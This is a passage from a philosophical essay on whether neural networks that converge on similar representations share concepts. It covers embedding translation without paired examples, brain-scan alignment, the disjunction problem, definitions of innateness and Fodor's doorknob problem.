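Churchland accepts that a symmetrical structure has several equally good translations, but he expects such structures to be extremely rare because networks have so many connections of different strengths. He is probably right about perfect symmetry, but real networks match only approximately, so nearly symmetrical structures could also be mistranslated. If two networks differ by more than the small irregularity that distinguishes the right pairing from a wrong one, the wrong pairing may fit better. Experiments can test whether this happens in practice.

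### Matching two spaces without paired examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, using networks that turn a piece of text into a vector, called an embedding. Their program, vec2vec, learns to translate one network's embeddings into another's without being given both networks' embeddings of the same text. It has a separate adapter for each network and a shared component that maps all the embeddings into a common space.

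"Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings" tests vec2vec, a method for translating one network's embeddings into another's. For one pair of networks, the test compared each translated embedding with 8,192 embeddings from the second network. The nearest one came from the same text 99% of the time, and the correct one had an average rank of 1.19. A naive baseline had an average rank of about 4,169, roughly what guessing would give. The translated embeddings only approximately matched the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.80. vec2vec had also learned from the same collection of texts that supplied the test items, so success on very different material would be more impressive.

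This blind matching would be harder between images and text, and researchers have begun to work on it. Even ten categories have 45 distances between them, which a matching program can use to choose among 3,628,800 possible pairings. Vision and language networks agree on an item's general neighbourhood but rarely on its nearest neighbour among millions, so blind matching will probably work better for broad categories than for individual images.

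Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied the idea to brain scans of eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs. Most of the photographs were different for each person. The researchers matched two people's responses in three stages:

1. For each person separately, they trained an encoder that turns a scan into a short vector. Each person had seen the same photograph up to three times, and training made the vectors for those repeated viewings alike.
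2. They grouped each person's vectors into clusters and paired the clusters of the two people by comparing how similar the clusters were to one another. This is much like Churchland's procedure, but in many more dimensions.
3. They used the paired clusters as landmarks to guess which vectors corresponded, and found the rotation or reflection that best fitted the guesses. They then improved the guesses and repeated the process. This stage was an adaptation of *mini-vec2vec* (2025), a simpler version of vec2vec that uses linear transformations.

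They tested this on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen but that weren't used in the matching. They rotated one person's vector for a photograph into another person's space and looked for the nearest vector. It belonged to the same photograph 78% of the time on average, compared with 0.2% by chance. Combining the rotations for all eight people into one common space raised this to 82%. Learning the rotation from photographs that both people had seen gave 88%, so accuracy was only a little lower without paired examples.

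Matching the shapes from different random starting points sometimes led to different rotations, so the researchers produced ten candidates for each pair of people and chose the set that was most consistent across all eight. Going from the first person's space to the second's and then to the third's should give the same result as going directly from the first to the third. The differing rotations could mean that two people's structures sometimes match almost equally well in several ways, or only that the search can get stuck.

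Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also note that they used the same encoder design and training objective for everyone, which may account for some of the agreement. And finding the right photograph does not require the distances to be the same. The correlation between two people's tables of distances averaged only 0.63, although noise in the scans must have lowered it somewhat.

Artificial networks matched people less well than people matched each other. The researchers fitted a similarly rigid transformation from each of four networks to the brain vectors, this time using paired examples. With the best network, this identified the right photograph 29% of the time. A more flexible linear transformation raised the best result to 51%. This suggests that the networks contain much of the relevant information but arrange it differently from brains.

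### What a successful match leaves open

These experiments are good evidence against the worry about symmetry, at least for the texts and photographs tested. The structures were irregular enough to determine which point goes with which, and Tiffany's complaint is much weaker if researchers can recover the pairing without using outside causes.

A match between two similarity structures does not show what either one represents. Two islands could have exactly the same coastline, hills and roads. A map of one would then fit a map of the other perfectly, and in only one way if the islands were irregular, but the maps would still be of different islands. Each is a map of its own island because of something outside the maps, such as which island the surveyor walked over or which one travellers use the map to cross.

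Churchland could say that the two maps have the same content in his sense, because they portray an island in the same way. But the researchers relied on outside causes to check their results, counting a match as correct if the two vectors came from the same text or photograph. Without that check, they would have known only that two shapes fit together.

### The horse mistaken for a dog

Fodor identified a serious problem, the disjunction problem, with the obvious suggestion that a state is about whatever causes it. If that were right, no state could ever misrepresent anything. Suppose a state in someone's brain becomes active whenever she sees a dog, and one evening, in bad light, a horse activates it too. She has apparently mistaken a horse for a dog. But if the state is about whatever activates it, it was always about things that are either dogs or horses in bad light, and she made no mistake.

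The theory also has to explain why the state is about the dog and not about the other causes in the chain. The dog activates the state by reflecting light into the eye, where the light forms a pattern on the retina, so the light and the pattern also cause the state.

Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that alignment scores, such as those behind the Platonic hypothesis, cannot solve the disjunction problem. Applied to the example of the horse, their argument goes as follows:

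1. An alignment score compares how two networks arrange their activations for the same inputs.
2. Two networks could have identical arrangements in which horses in bad light lie among the dogs.
3. Perhaps both networks represent dogs and make the same mistake. Perhaps both correctly represent things that are either dogs or horses in bad light. The activations, and therefore the score, are the same in both cases.
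4. So the score can't show which content the states have, or whether they have any.

This argument seems right, and it applies to every measure of similarity, and even to a perfect match found without paired examples. A shared mistake can even raise the similarity score, as happened with the chemistry models.

Landau and Keren also claim support from Gröger and colleagues, but they summarize that work inaccurately. Gröger and colleagues' proofs concern how similar two models' representations will seem by chance when the representations are unrelated. Landau and Keren say the proofs show that larger models have more accidental correlations between their activations and "target properties", such as whether a picture shows a dog, but the proofs do not involve properties of the inputs. Gröger and colleagues also found that, after correction, models still agree on which inputs are neighbours.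 Landau and Keren describe this as agreement on "task-relevant" structures, although Gröger and colleagues did not test whether it helps with any task.

The argument doesn't depend on this support. Correcting for chance removes agreement that comes from luck, but a horse in bad light activates the state because it looks like a dog. The disjunction problem would remain even if two networks agreed perfectly on an unlimited number of inputs.

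### Content as a matter of use

Many philosophers try to solve the disjunction problem by considering what a state is for. On Ruth Millikan's theory, as Landau and Keren describe it, a state's content depends on its function, which depends on how the state helped ancestors act successfully. If the state evolved because it helped animals respond appropriately to dogs, it is about dogs. If a horse activates it, that is a malfunction or a mistake. Millikan also emphasises the parts of the system that use the state. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, quote her requirement that representations "must function as representations for the system itself".

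Artificial networks have no evolutionary ancestors, so they raise the same question as a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical duplicate of a living person. The duplicate behaves just as the person would but has no evolutionary history. If content requires such a history, the duplicate's states are not about anything.

Nicholas Shea accepts that the duplicate would have no settled content at first, but thinks it would acquire some as it interacted with its surroundings, learned from feedback and developed stable ways of acting that work. Landau and Keren think this makes his theory better suited to artificial networks, whose training also adjusts them according to success and failure.

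Theories of this kind can still give similarity structure a role. Mamak and Miłkowski argue that a structural similarity can provide content when a mechanism uses it, such as by comparing several sources of information and detecting when they conflict. Merely responding to an input is not enough, since a typewriter responds to every keystroke regardless of what the text means. By this standard, a researcher's table of similarities might describe a pattern that the network never uses.

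Evidence about how networks use their representations can reveal differences that alignment scores miss. Suppose two networks with identical early layers each control the gate of an enclosure. In both, a horse in bad light produces the same early-layer activations as a dog. One network learned to open its gate only for dogs, and training corrected it whenever it opened for a horse. The other learned to open for either animal. Every alignment score between their early layers is perfect, but if a horse arrives at dusk and both gates open, only the first network has made a mistake.

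To discover this, a researcher would have to identify which later parts of each network use the activations, change the activations to see how the gate responds, and look at what training rewarded. Landau and Keren recommend this kind of research into the mechanisms inside networks. Model stitching comes closer to it than similarity scores do, and so does comparing how a shared feature affects the outputs of different language models.

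Evidence about use might also show that networks with similar structures have different concepts. Training rewards a language model for predicting words, and a vision network perhaps for choosing labels. If that determines what their states are for, a state in the language model might be about patterns in text, and its counterpart in the vision network might be about how photographs look. Neither would then be about dogs. A defender of shared content could reply that the language model predicts well partly because people write about dogs as they really are, so a full explanation of its success has to mention dogs. It is unclear how far back such an explanation has to go.

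This is a problem for the argument from convergence. Agreement between networks with different tasks is better evidence about the world than agreement between networks with the same task, because a shared task can't explain it. But if content depends on use, the more the tasks differ, the less reason we have to think the matching states are about the same things.

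## Does convergence count against innate concepts?

Even if networks with similar representations have the same concepts, it doesn't follow that those concepts are not innate. According to the argument from convergence, learners that had little in common at the start agree at the end, so the data must have supplied what they agree on. But since the 1960s, many linguists have taken agreement between learners as evidence of what the learners were born with.

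### Children who reach the same grammar

English speakers turn "The man is tall" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child who hears only short sentences could explain this pattern with a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "is" or "will") or with one that moves the main auxiliary, which belongs to the whole sentence and not to a clause inside it. The rules give different results for "The man who is tall is in the room". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Is the man who is tall in the room?", while moving the first one gives the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is in the room?" According to Dupre's survey of the debate, *Innateness and Language*, children never make that mistake.

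Noam Chomsky built his poverty of the stimulus argument on cases like this. Applied to questions, Dupre's version of it runs roughly as follows:

1. Children acquire the rule about the main auxiliary.
2. They hear different sentences, and some of them may hear none that would tell the two rules apart.
3. A general-purpose ability to find patterns would lead these children to the first-auxiliary rule, which only requires keeping track of word order.
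4. So something in their endowment steers them to the other rule.
5. That rule depends on notions like "main auxiliary", which have no use outside language, so this part of the endowment is specific to language.

Critics have disputed the second step. The fifth step also needs a separate defence, because the first four show only that something innate guides the child.

In *Initial States and Steady States*, Chomsky treats the state a child starts in as a function that turns experience into a final state:

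final state = F(experience)

Chomsky reasoned that if children with many different experiences arrive at the same grammar, much of the grammar presumably comes from what is innate in them. In a neural network, the training data corresponds to experience, and the architecture, learning rule and starting weights correspond to what is innate. Huh and colleagues found that vision networks and language models group things in partly the same way, although vision networks learn from photographs and language models from text. By Chomsky's reasoning, this agreement would come from the networks' innate part. Huh and colleagues attribute it to the world, because the world is the common source of the photographs and the text.

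Both inferences can be reasonable because they rest on different claims about the input. Chomsky held that the sentences children hear do not determine the rule they end up with. Huh and colleagues hold that photographs and captions both contain information about which things occur together. The nativist argument therefore rests mainly on the poverty of the input. Agreement among children adds some support by showing that they don't guess the rule, since guesses would vary from child to child.

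The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi counts a cognitive capacity as innate if it tends to arise from input that is impoverished compared with the capacity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). By that standard, language models are poor candidates for having innate concepts, however closely their representations agree, because they learn from far more words than any child hears.

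### Innateness as insensitivity to the environment

There are many rival definitions. The encyclopedia cites a review that counted 26. Two of the best-known treat convergence very differently.

The first comes from Ariew's *Innateness and Canalization* (1996), which begins with an observation by the ethologist Konrad Lorenz. A female mallard raised entirely among pintail ducks shows no sexual interest in pintail drakes, but she performs the courtship behaviour of her own species the first time she sees a male mallard. Lorenz called such behaviour innate because the bird had no chance to learn it. His critics replied that no trait develops from genes alone, since even an isolated duckling grows up in some environment.

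Ariew's solution uses the biologist C. H. Waddington's idea of canalization. On this account, a trait is innate for a given genotype to the degree that development is bound to produce it despite variation in conditions at the start and along the way. Limbs are highly canalized because they develop in all but the harshest environments, while knowing French is not, because it takes very specific experience.

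Ariew's definition is a problem for anyone who uses convergence as evidence against nativism. If networks with different seeds and different training data form the same representation, that representation is robust to variation in both the starting point and the course of learning. It is therefore more canalized, and by this definition more innate, than a representation that changes with the seed and the data. Perfect agreement between text and image models would then seem to strongly support nativism.

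However, the definition may count too much as innate. *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance* (Mallon and Weinberg, 2006) uses as its main examples the belief that water is wet and a species of gut bacterium. Practically everyone acquires both, however else their surroundings differ, but people learn that water is wet from contact with water and get the bacterium from food and drink.

Ariew recognised the problem and later distinguished development that is insensitive to the environment from development that is sensitive only to features of the environment that stay the same. He counted only the first as canalized. Mallon and Weinberg accept the distinction but argue that his definition doesn't capture it, because both kinds of trait appear throughout the normal range of environments. Widening the range doesn't help much. Someone who lived on orange juice and never encountered water would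 lack the belief that water is wet, but including this case would make the belief count as only slightly less innate. A wider range could also exclude traits that ought to count. Having ten fingers seems innate if anything does, yet thalidomide during pregnancy can prevent it.

Networks' representations are like the mallard's courtship if they agree because training is insensitive to the data, and more like the belief that water is wet if they agree because different data sets have the same statistics. Researchers can't raise children without water, but they can change the statistics in a network's data and see whether the representation changes too. The idealised contrastive proof implies that it must change. The chemistry models are some evidence that this happens in real networks, since those trained on different collections differed even when they had the same architecture.

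These results favour the empiricist, but they are cases of representations changing with the data. Agreement alone could not have provided that evidence.

Researchers can also run the equivalent of Lorenz's isolation experiment by testing an untrained network. The results depend on what they measure. Dravid and colleagues found few matching units in untrained networks, but the untrained language models in *Convergence Without Understanding* had a higher average CKA than trained ones. Random weights can preserve similarities already in the input, so the higher score isn't a sign of innate concepts. But to credit training with any agreement, researchers have to subtract what was there before.

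### Innateness as the limit of psychological explanation

According to Mallon and Weinberg, the philosopher Richard Samuels considers a mental structure innate if a correct psychological theory refers to it but none explains how people acquire it. Another science, such as neurobiology, may be able to explain that. Samuels calls such structures psychological primitives.

This would make knowledge of Latin innate in someone who got it by swallowing a pill that rearranged her brain chemistry. To exclude such cases, Samuels adds that the structure must arise in the normal course of development.

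On this definition, whether a representation is innate depends on how each network got it, not on whether other networks share it. A contrastive learner places rain near thunder because the two occur together in its data. If that is a psychological explanation, the representation isn't innate, even if every other learner has the same one. The architecture and learning rule would be primitives, because training presupposes them and can't explain them.

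It is less clear that this is a psychological explanation. Samuels's examples of psychological processes include conditioning, perception and inference. Gradient descent resembles conditioning because errors change what the network does next time, but it is also a series of calculations on weights, none of which involves rain or thunder. Mallon and Weinberg object that nobody has distinguished psychological explanations from other kinds clearly enough to base a definition on the distinction, and neural networks seem to support their objection.

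An engineer can give a network the equivalent of the Latin pill by copying a trained network's weights into it. The new network then has all the old one's representations without having processed a single example. Developers often start training from such weights, so a network can begin with what another one learned. Ariew describes something similar in fruit flies. Waddington exposed embryos to ether, which made some of them develop a second thorax, and he selectively bred flies with this tendency. After about twenty generations, some flies developed the second thorax without any ether. The acquired trait had become innate, at least by Ariew's definition. Two networks that start from the same trained weights could likewise agree because of what they inherited, so an experiment on convergence needs to rule this out.

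Mallon and Weinberg propose a third definition, by which a trait is innate if it develops across normal environments through a closed process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a closed process can produce only one or a few outcomes, whereas an open process can produce many, depending on the environment. Gradient descent is about as open as a process can be, because the same procedure can train networks to name photographs, predict text or do clock arithmetic. By this definition, what a network learns through gradient descent would not be innate even if every network learned it.

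This is probably the most useful of the three definitions for neural networks, because it distinguishes the mallard's courtship from the belief that water is wet. It also means that agreement isn't enough to make a concept innate, so neither nativists nor empiricists can rely on convergence alone.

### Rewired ferrets and people blind from birth

The brain can reorganise itself after an injury or an unusual experience. Many researchers take this plasticity as evidence against innate concepts, since a brain whose parts can take on almost any function seems unlikely to have built-in systems for particular subjects. Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, argue that the details of how plasticity works support innate concepts instead.

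In the most famous case, surgeons redirected the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. This auditory area developed groups of cells that respond to lines at particular angles, as the visual area normally does. As adults, the ferrets could approach objects they could detect only by sight. Here, data seem to have shaped a general-purpose learner.

Laurence and Margolis reply that the auditory area's overall wiring hardly changed. The visual area normally feeds many other areas, which deal with properties such as shape and speed, and the rewired ferrets did not develop copies of those areas. Hearing and vision may also need similar calculations. For example, the brain may treat a sharp change in pitch much like a movement in space. If so, the auditory area could handle some visual input without becoming a different kind of system.

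Their main evidence comes from people who have been blind from birth or early childhood. These people use "visual" parts of the brain for touch and hearing. When researchers disrupted those parts with magnetic pulses, blind people had trouble identifying Braille letters, while sighted people doing a comparable touch task were unaffected. That is plasticity, but the areas often keep their usual jobs:

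- One visual area represents where things are. In blind people, it was more active when they judged where a sound came from than when they judged what kind of sound it was. The same held for touches on the fingers.
- Another area normally registers the direction of visual movement. In blind people, it responded to sounds moving left or right.
- A larger region separates living things from artefacts, with artefacts nearer the middle of the brain and living things further out. Researchers read out words for animals and artefacts and asked people to judge their sizes. Blind and sighted people showed the same layout.

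Laurence and Margolis conclude that plasticity operates within limits that the brain sets in advance. They present this as an inference to the best explanation, not a proof.

Laurence and Margolis's argument from blind and sighted people has the same form as Huh and colleagues' argument from text and image models. In both, learners that get very different input turn out alike, and the explanation is something they share. Laurence and Margolis attribute the similarity to the innate organisation of the brain, while Huh and colleagues attribute it to the world. But blind and sighted people also share a world, and text and image models also share much of what is built into them before training. Each side therefore needs a reason to discount the factor the other side chose.

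Laurence and Margolis have a fairly good reason to doubt that the world explains the similarity between blind and sighted people, because their evidence concerns where the brain processes each category. Blind people can learn the difference between animals and tools from touch, sound and conversation, so the world could explain why they draw the distinction. It is much harder to see how it could explain why artefacts are processed nearer the middle of the brain in both groups. Convergence research has no comparable evidence, because it measures whether two networks arrange inputs alike, regardless of where in each network this happens.

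But location is weaker evidence for innate concepts than for innate wiring. Laurence and Margolis themselves mention that literate people use the same small region to recognise written words, to within a few millimetres, whatever language they read. Writing is far too recent for evolution to have produced a system for reading. They suggest that the region has innate structure and connections that happen to suit reading. If so, a fixed location doesn't require an innate concept of a letter, and the location for animals may not require an innate concept of an animal either.

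A patient called Adam provides more direct evidence. He suffered brain damage when he was a day old. At 16, his knowledge of non-living things was normal or nearly so, but he answered questions about living things no better than chance, whether or not the questions were about appearance. The rest of his brain had not taken over this function in 16 years. The researchers who studied him concluded that the human genome specifies the distinction between living and non-living things. That is a lot to conclude from one patient, but his deficit is hard to explain if the cortex is a single general-purpose learner.

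A learner that shared our world but not our genome would help to separate the two explanations. Neural networks come close, but they learn from human records, so even their agreement with people would not show that people learn a concept rather than being born with it. Language models pick up the way people see colours from such records. In the same way, if people had an innate concept of an animal, it would shape their books, photographs and captions, and networks trained on these could learn it.

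### What each kind of experiment can rule out

How sensitive a trait is to the environment may depend on which part of the environment changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery. The brown-headed cowbird's song depends little on hearing other males, while the song sparrow's depends on it heavily. But the cowbird's song is much more sensitive than the song sparrow's to how females respond during courtship, so neither song is simply more innate than the other. The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill recommends that anyone who calls a trait innate specify which differences in the environment do not affect it.

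The same advice suits convergence. An experiment changes something about the networks and leaves the rest alone, and agreement counts only against explanations that depend on what changed:

| What differs | What the networks usually share | What agreement would rule out as the cause | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Architecture, learning rule, task and data | The particular starting weights | Li and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues found some matching units, but most had no close match |
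| Architecture | Learning rule, and often task and data | The details of one design | Edamadaka and colleagues found that chemistry models trained on the same data were alike on familiar materials |
| Learning rule | Final architecture, task and data | Anything peculiar to gradient descent | Kumar and colleagues found that bred and trained skull networks were organised differently |
| Objective | Data, learning rule and often architecture | The labels or other targets | Bansal and colleagues could stitch together networks trained with and without labels, but CKA was low in some layers |
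| Data of the same kind | Learning rule, and often architecture | The peculiarities of one collection | Lenc and Vedaldi could exchange early layers between networks trained on different photographs, but later layers less well |
| Kind of data | Learning rule, often the transformer design, and a common source in the world and the human record | Anything found in only one kind of data | Huh and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues found partial agreement |

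Real experiments don't separate these factors as cleanly as the table does. Lenc and Vedaldi's networks were trained on different labels as well as different photographs, and most comparisons between image and text networks also change the architecture and the objective. Agreement is more impressive when networks differ in these extra ways, but if they disagree, it is hard to tell which difference was responsible.

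The learning rule is the least explored of these factors. Nearly all the networks in the other rows learned by some form of gradient descent, so comparing them can't show what it contributes. Ariew describes the same problem with heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Suppose everyone in a population has opposable thumbs except a few people whose mothers took a harmful drug during pregnancy. All the variation then comes from the environment, so heritability is very low, although genes clearly have a great deal to do with thumbs. Similarly, gradient descent could be essential to a representation that every network shares. The skull networks give some reason to take this possibility seriously.

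To compare the effects of architecture and data directly, researchers need to vary both, for example by training two architectures on each of two data sets. They can then check whether networks with the same architecture but different data are more alike than networks with the same data but different architectures. Edamadaka and colleagues' chemistry models allow roughly this comparison. Training data mattered more for familiar materials, and architecture mattered more for unfamiliar molecules. This makes sense, because when a network has learned little about an input, its representation of that input can only depend on its architecture.

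Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show that data matter more than architecture in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Elliott Sober, illustrates this with maize. A plant may differ in height from a second plant because of its genes and from a third because of the fertiliser, so whether genes or fertiliser matter more depends on which plants are compared. Similarly, a researcher could make either data or architecture matter more by choosing which networks to compare. Two slightly different transformers, one trained on English and the other on protein sequences, would differ mainly because of their data. A network with one layer and a network with eighty, trained on random halves of the same collection, would differ mainly because of their architecture. A claim that one factor matters more therefore needs to state how much each factor varied.

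### Innate concepts and innate biases

A learner's innate endowment might include a concept, such as ANIMAL. It might instead include a special-purpose learning system, such as one that learns faces quickly but has no particular face built in. Or it might include only general biases that apply to any subject, such as the preference for simple solutions that Huh and colleagues propose.

As Laurence and Margolis define the dispute, empiricists and nativists both accept that the mind has innate general biases. No serious empiricist thinks the mind starts as a blank slate, since a mind with no innate structure couldn't learn. The two sides disagree about whether innate concepts or special-purpose systems also play a substantial part.

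Networks can therefore share many built-in features without this being evidence for nativism. A shared learning rule undermines the premise that nothing built in explains their agreement, but gradient descent contains nothing specific to animals, numbers or other minds. Some architectures are a little more specialised. A convolutional network, for example, has a built-in assumption that a useful pattern can appear anywhere in an image. This assumption is a bias towards a certain kind of data, which is still far from being a concept.

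Networks can help the empiricist more by providing examples of successful general-purpose learning than by converging with one another. The third step of the poverty of the stimulus argument was that such learning would lead a child to the wrong rule. Even a single network that reached the right rule from the sentences a child hears, with no built-in grammar, would be strong evidence against that step. Further networks that reached the same rule would mainly show that the first one's success wasn't due to a lucky random seed.

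Dupre explains that this standard is demanding because the empiricist has to answer the argument separately for every feature of language that nativists cite. The child must also be able to notice and process the evidence in the input. Most large language models learn from too much text to meet the standard. Models trained on about 100 million words are more promising.

A moderate nativist can accept everything that convergence research has found so far. Laurence and Margolis reject Fodor's view that the concept CARBURETOR is innate, and they see no need for PASTA to be innate either. They think that people probably have innate concepts or special-purpose systems for things like objects, agents, number, food and danger, and that general-purpose learning accounts for much of the rest. Networks might need huge amounts of data because they lack these innate concepts and systems. Moderate nativists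 would have more reason to worry if networks with only general biases learned about agents and number as early, and from as little experience, as infants do.

A moderate empiricist can accept that networks agree partly because they share learning biases, as long as those biases are general. Laurence and Margolis cite the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland as an example. Rogers and McClelland argue that a general-purpose neural network can explain how adults organise their knowledge of the world, though they allow a few innate exceptions, such as a liking for fat and sugar. Their position would be hard to defend if networks organised knowledge as people do only when engineers built in separate systems for animals, tools and faces.

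Fodor would have said that both moderates overlook that training can only select from the representations an architecture makes possible, so whatever a learner reaches was already available to it. That argument is about the range of concepts a learner could ever have, so it would be just as strong if no two networks shared any representations.

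## Does convergence show that the concepts were learned, not triggered?

Fodor could accept that the data determine which representations a network ends up with and still deny that it learned them. Pressing a button on a jukebox triggers a particular song, which the jukebox didn't have to learn. Experience might trigger concepts in the same way, by selecting them from a built-in stock without being evidence for anything.

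### Why doorknobs and not giraffes

The main difficulty for this view is the doorknob problem, which Fodor raised in 1998. If experience merely causes people to acquire a concept, they might as easily get DOORKNOB from seeing giraffes or, in Rule and Piantadosi's example, SATURN from first seeing a swan. Fodor answered that part of being a doorknob is having a certain effect on minds like ours, much as a joke is funny partly because people laugh at it.

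This is much less plausible for some other concepts. Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* gives the example of a baby who learns to recognise a particular man, John. She has to see John to learn this, but being John doesn't depend on how he strikes people. Fodor's answer therefore can't explain why she gets the concept JOHN from John rather than from someone else.

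Margolis and Laurence add cases that depend on culture. People before Newton saw as many falling rocks as we do without acquiring his concept of gravity. No living person has been to purgatory, so Catholics must get the concept PURGATORY from things like sermons and books, which can teach it only to people who understand them. Fodor could reply that culture affects which stereotypes people learn, and that the brain then turns these into concepts. But Margolis and Laurence note that cultures draw the boundaries between colours differently even though the best examples of each basic colour are much the same everywhere, so different stereotypes can't explain the different boundaries.

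Fodor assumed that a new concept must be acquired through a process that is either rational, like weighing evidence, or brute, like a blow to the head. Antony (2020), in *Not rational, but not brutely causal either*, argues that there is a third kind of process, which she calls "intelligible-causal", and that it better answers the doorknob problem. Training a neural network may be an example of this third kind.

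### What convergence adds to the doorknob problem

None of these philosophers applies the doorknob problem to convergence between networks, but it suggests an argument. As the weather example showed, where a contrastive learner places thunder depends on what thunder occurs with in its data. Bare triggering doesn't explain why the outcome matches the experience. A system with a separate trigger for every pattern of weather could produce the same match, but it would need triggers even for patterns that never occur in nature, whereas gradient descent needs only one general procedure.

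This evidence comes from how the representation changes with the data. Agreement alone couldn't provide it, because triggering can make learners agree too.

Agreement could matter more for Fodor's own answer, which is that doorknobs belong together only because of their effect on minds like ours. If that is right, a learner with a very different mind should have no reason to group them as we do. If it grouped them that way anyway, doorknobs would seem to have something else in common.

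But this would count against Fodor only if the learner had neither human-made data nor biases similar to ours, and today's vision and language networks don't meet that condition. A network could learn which jokes are funny from recordings of audiences laughing, but that wouldn't show that being funny has nothing to do with people. Similarly, a network could learn to group doorknobs from captions written by people whom doorknobs strike in the usual way. Networks trained on protein structures depend less on human descriptions, but how a protein folds doesn't depend on how it strikes anyone, so their agreement can't refute a theory about doorknobs.

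### How training can create a representation

Shea's account of how a network acquires a new representation starts from one of Fodor's objections to connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks. Connectionists say that mental representations are distributed over many units, and Fodor asked what these units are. If they are neurons, he argued, the claim is only about how the brain implements a mind. If they are simpler representations, connectionism is another attempt to build concepts out of parts, and he thought the earlier attempts had failed.

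Shea replies that the units can carry information without representing anything. One thing carries correlational information about another if its presence changes the other's probability. A wet pavement carries information about rain, but it doesn't misrepresent anything if the water came from a hose. Nearly everything carries such information, so carrying it isn't enough for representation. In one version of Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks, for example, each input unit held a single binary digit. Each digit correlates with many things, but it takes eight digits together to represent a quantity of light.

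His main example is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987. It learned to turn English spelling into codes for speech sounds by adjusting its weights whenever its output was wrong. Before training, the activations in its hidden layer formed no relevant groups. After training, they formed one group for vowels and another for consonants, although the training signal applied only to the output layer. The later part of the network used this distinction to determine the sound.

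Shea applies two theories of content to show that the new groups are representations. Under one of them, Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory, a state is about zebras if zebras cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because zebras do. A horse may activate ZEBRA in bad light, but it wouldn't if zebras didn't. NETtalk's vowel group also correlates with certain letter shapes, but Shea argues that this is only because responding to vowels was useful for finding the right sound. This is debatable, because NETtalk receives only letters and could not track vowels without responding to letters.

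Shea's own theory, infotel semantics, gives a clearer result. On this theory, what a group represents depends on which of its correlations explains why training made the system behave as it does. Tracking vowels helped NETtalk produce the right sounds, so the group represents vowels.

If that is right, training has produced a new representation. The network did not acquire it by testing hypotheses about vowels or by defining a vowel as some complicated property of letter strings. The representation isn't innate either, because training explains where it came from. Shea thinks Fodor overlooked this possibility because he assumed that a psychological explanation of a new representation must show how it follows rationally from the contents of earlier ones. Fodor counted any representation that failed this test as innate.

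A nativist could object that people gave NETtalk the right answers, and that a list of speech sounds already contains the difference between vowels and consonants. This is a fair point, but Shea also mentions competitive networks, which sort their inputs into clusters without being given any answers.

The best nativist reply is probably that NETtalk learned a representation but not a concept. By 2008 Fodor accepted that people learn stereotypes from statistics. At the Cognitive Science Society's 2005 symposium, he had dismissed the idea that concepts are statistical clusters, because clusters don't combine as concepts do. He could say the same of NETtalk's vowel group. Shea switches between concepts and simpler representations because he thinks Fodor's argument applies to both. That is reasonable for answering the argument, but it leaves open whether NETtalk has anything that could be part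 of a thought. Convergence scores don't settle this, because they measure how similarly networks arrange inputs, not whether networks can combine what they represent.

### Does NETtalk's training count as learning?

At the symposium, Fodor imagined a person who studies hydrodynamics in the usual way and then has the concept DOG pop into her head. She has learned something, but she hasn't learned DOG. He concluded that "learning is not just a matter of being sensitive to the environment". The experience also has to be evidence for what the person acquires.

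NETtalk passes this test better than the student of hydrodynamics. It was corrected on speech sounds and came to distinguish kinds of speech sound, and corrections about something unrelated would probably have led to different groups. Each example also counted in favour of some settings of the weights and against others, so the examples were at least close to being evidence.

Fodor could use this against Shea by arguing that if the examples are evidence, then the weight settings must be hypotheses, and all of them were available from the start. Margolis and Laurence's point about human learning seems to answer this. If someone tests hypotheses only implicitly, there is no reason to think she already had an explicit representation of the concept. Similarly, a mathematician could describe every possible setting of NETtalk's weights, but nothing in the untrained network represented vowels.

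Margolis and Laurence describe typical cases of learning rather than define it. In these cases, the environment changes the mind, the system that changes has the function of responding in this way, and the content of the experience is related to the content of what the person learns. They find it ironic that Fodor asks for a definition, since he thinks hardly any words have one.

NETtalk clearly fits the first two parts of this description but fits the last part less well. The network learned about vowels from words that contain vowels, but Margolis and Laurence expect the process itself to depend on content. Shea says that content plays no such role, and he requires only a psychological process that extracts information from the environment.

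His standard seems closer to how people use the word. We say that a baby learns to recognise John even if she never reasons about his face. Shea describes a theory by John Morton and Mark Johnson on which newborns have an unlearned tendency to look at moving, face-like patterns. This gives a second system many examples of faces, from which it picks up what distinguishes one face from another. Evolution could have supplied the preference for faces, but not the information about what John looks like.

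### Acquiring ZEBRA

Margolis gave an account of primitive concepts in 1998 that gives existing concepts a larger role. He borrowed Fodor's view that ZEBRA is about zebras because of a causal connection to them, and asked what keeps this connection going. He and Laurence call whatever does so a sustaining mechanism. They describe how a child might acquire one:

1. She sees some zebras and records their shape, stripes and way of moving. She associates these with a new mental symbol, which becomes active when she sees something similar.
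2. She is disposed to assume that animals of one kind share a hidden essence that explains how they look.
3. If she finds out that a striped animal is really a painted horse, she withdraws the judgement that it is a zebra. The symbol therefore depends on zebras, not just on stripes.

The child needs other concepts to do all this, but ZEBRA is not made out of them. Someone else could recognise zebras in a different way and still have the same concept. Robert Rupert's 2001 account is similar. Rule and Piantadosi describe it as more concerned with philosophical issues than with the psychology of natural kinds such as animals.

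Fodor's best reply was that learning one thing can cause someone to acquire another without learning it. In his example, the ancient Greeks could think about stars even though they believed stars were holes in the heavens. Their theory connected them to stars, but it was hardly good evidence about stars. On his view, the child likewise learns a theory of zebras and acquires the concept ZEBRA without learning it. This reply also applies to Rupert, since he too relies on existing representations to connect a new symbol to the world.

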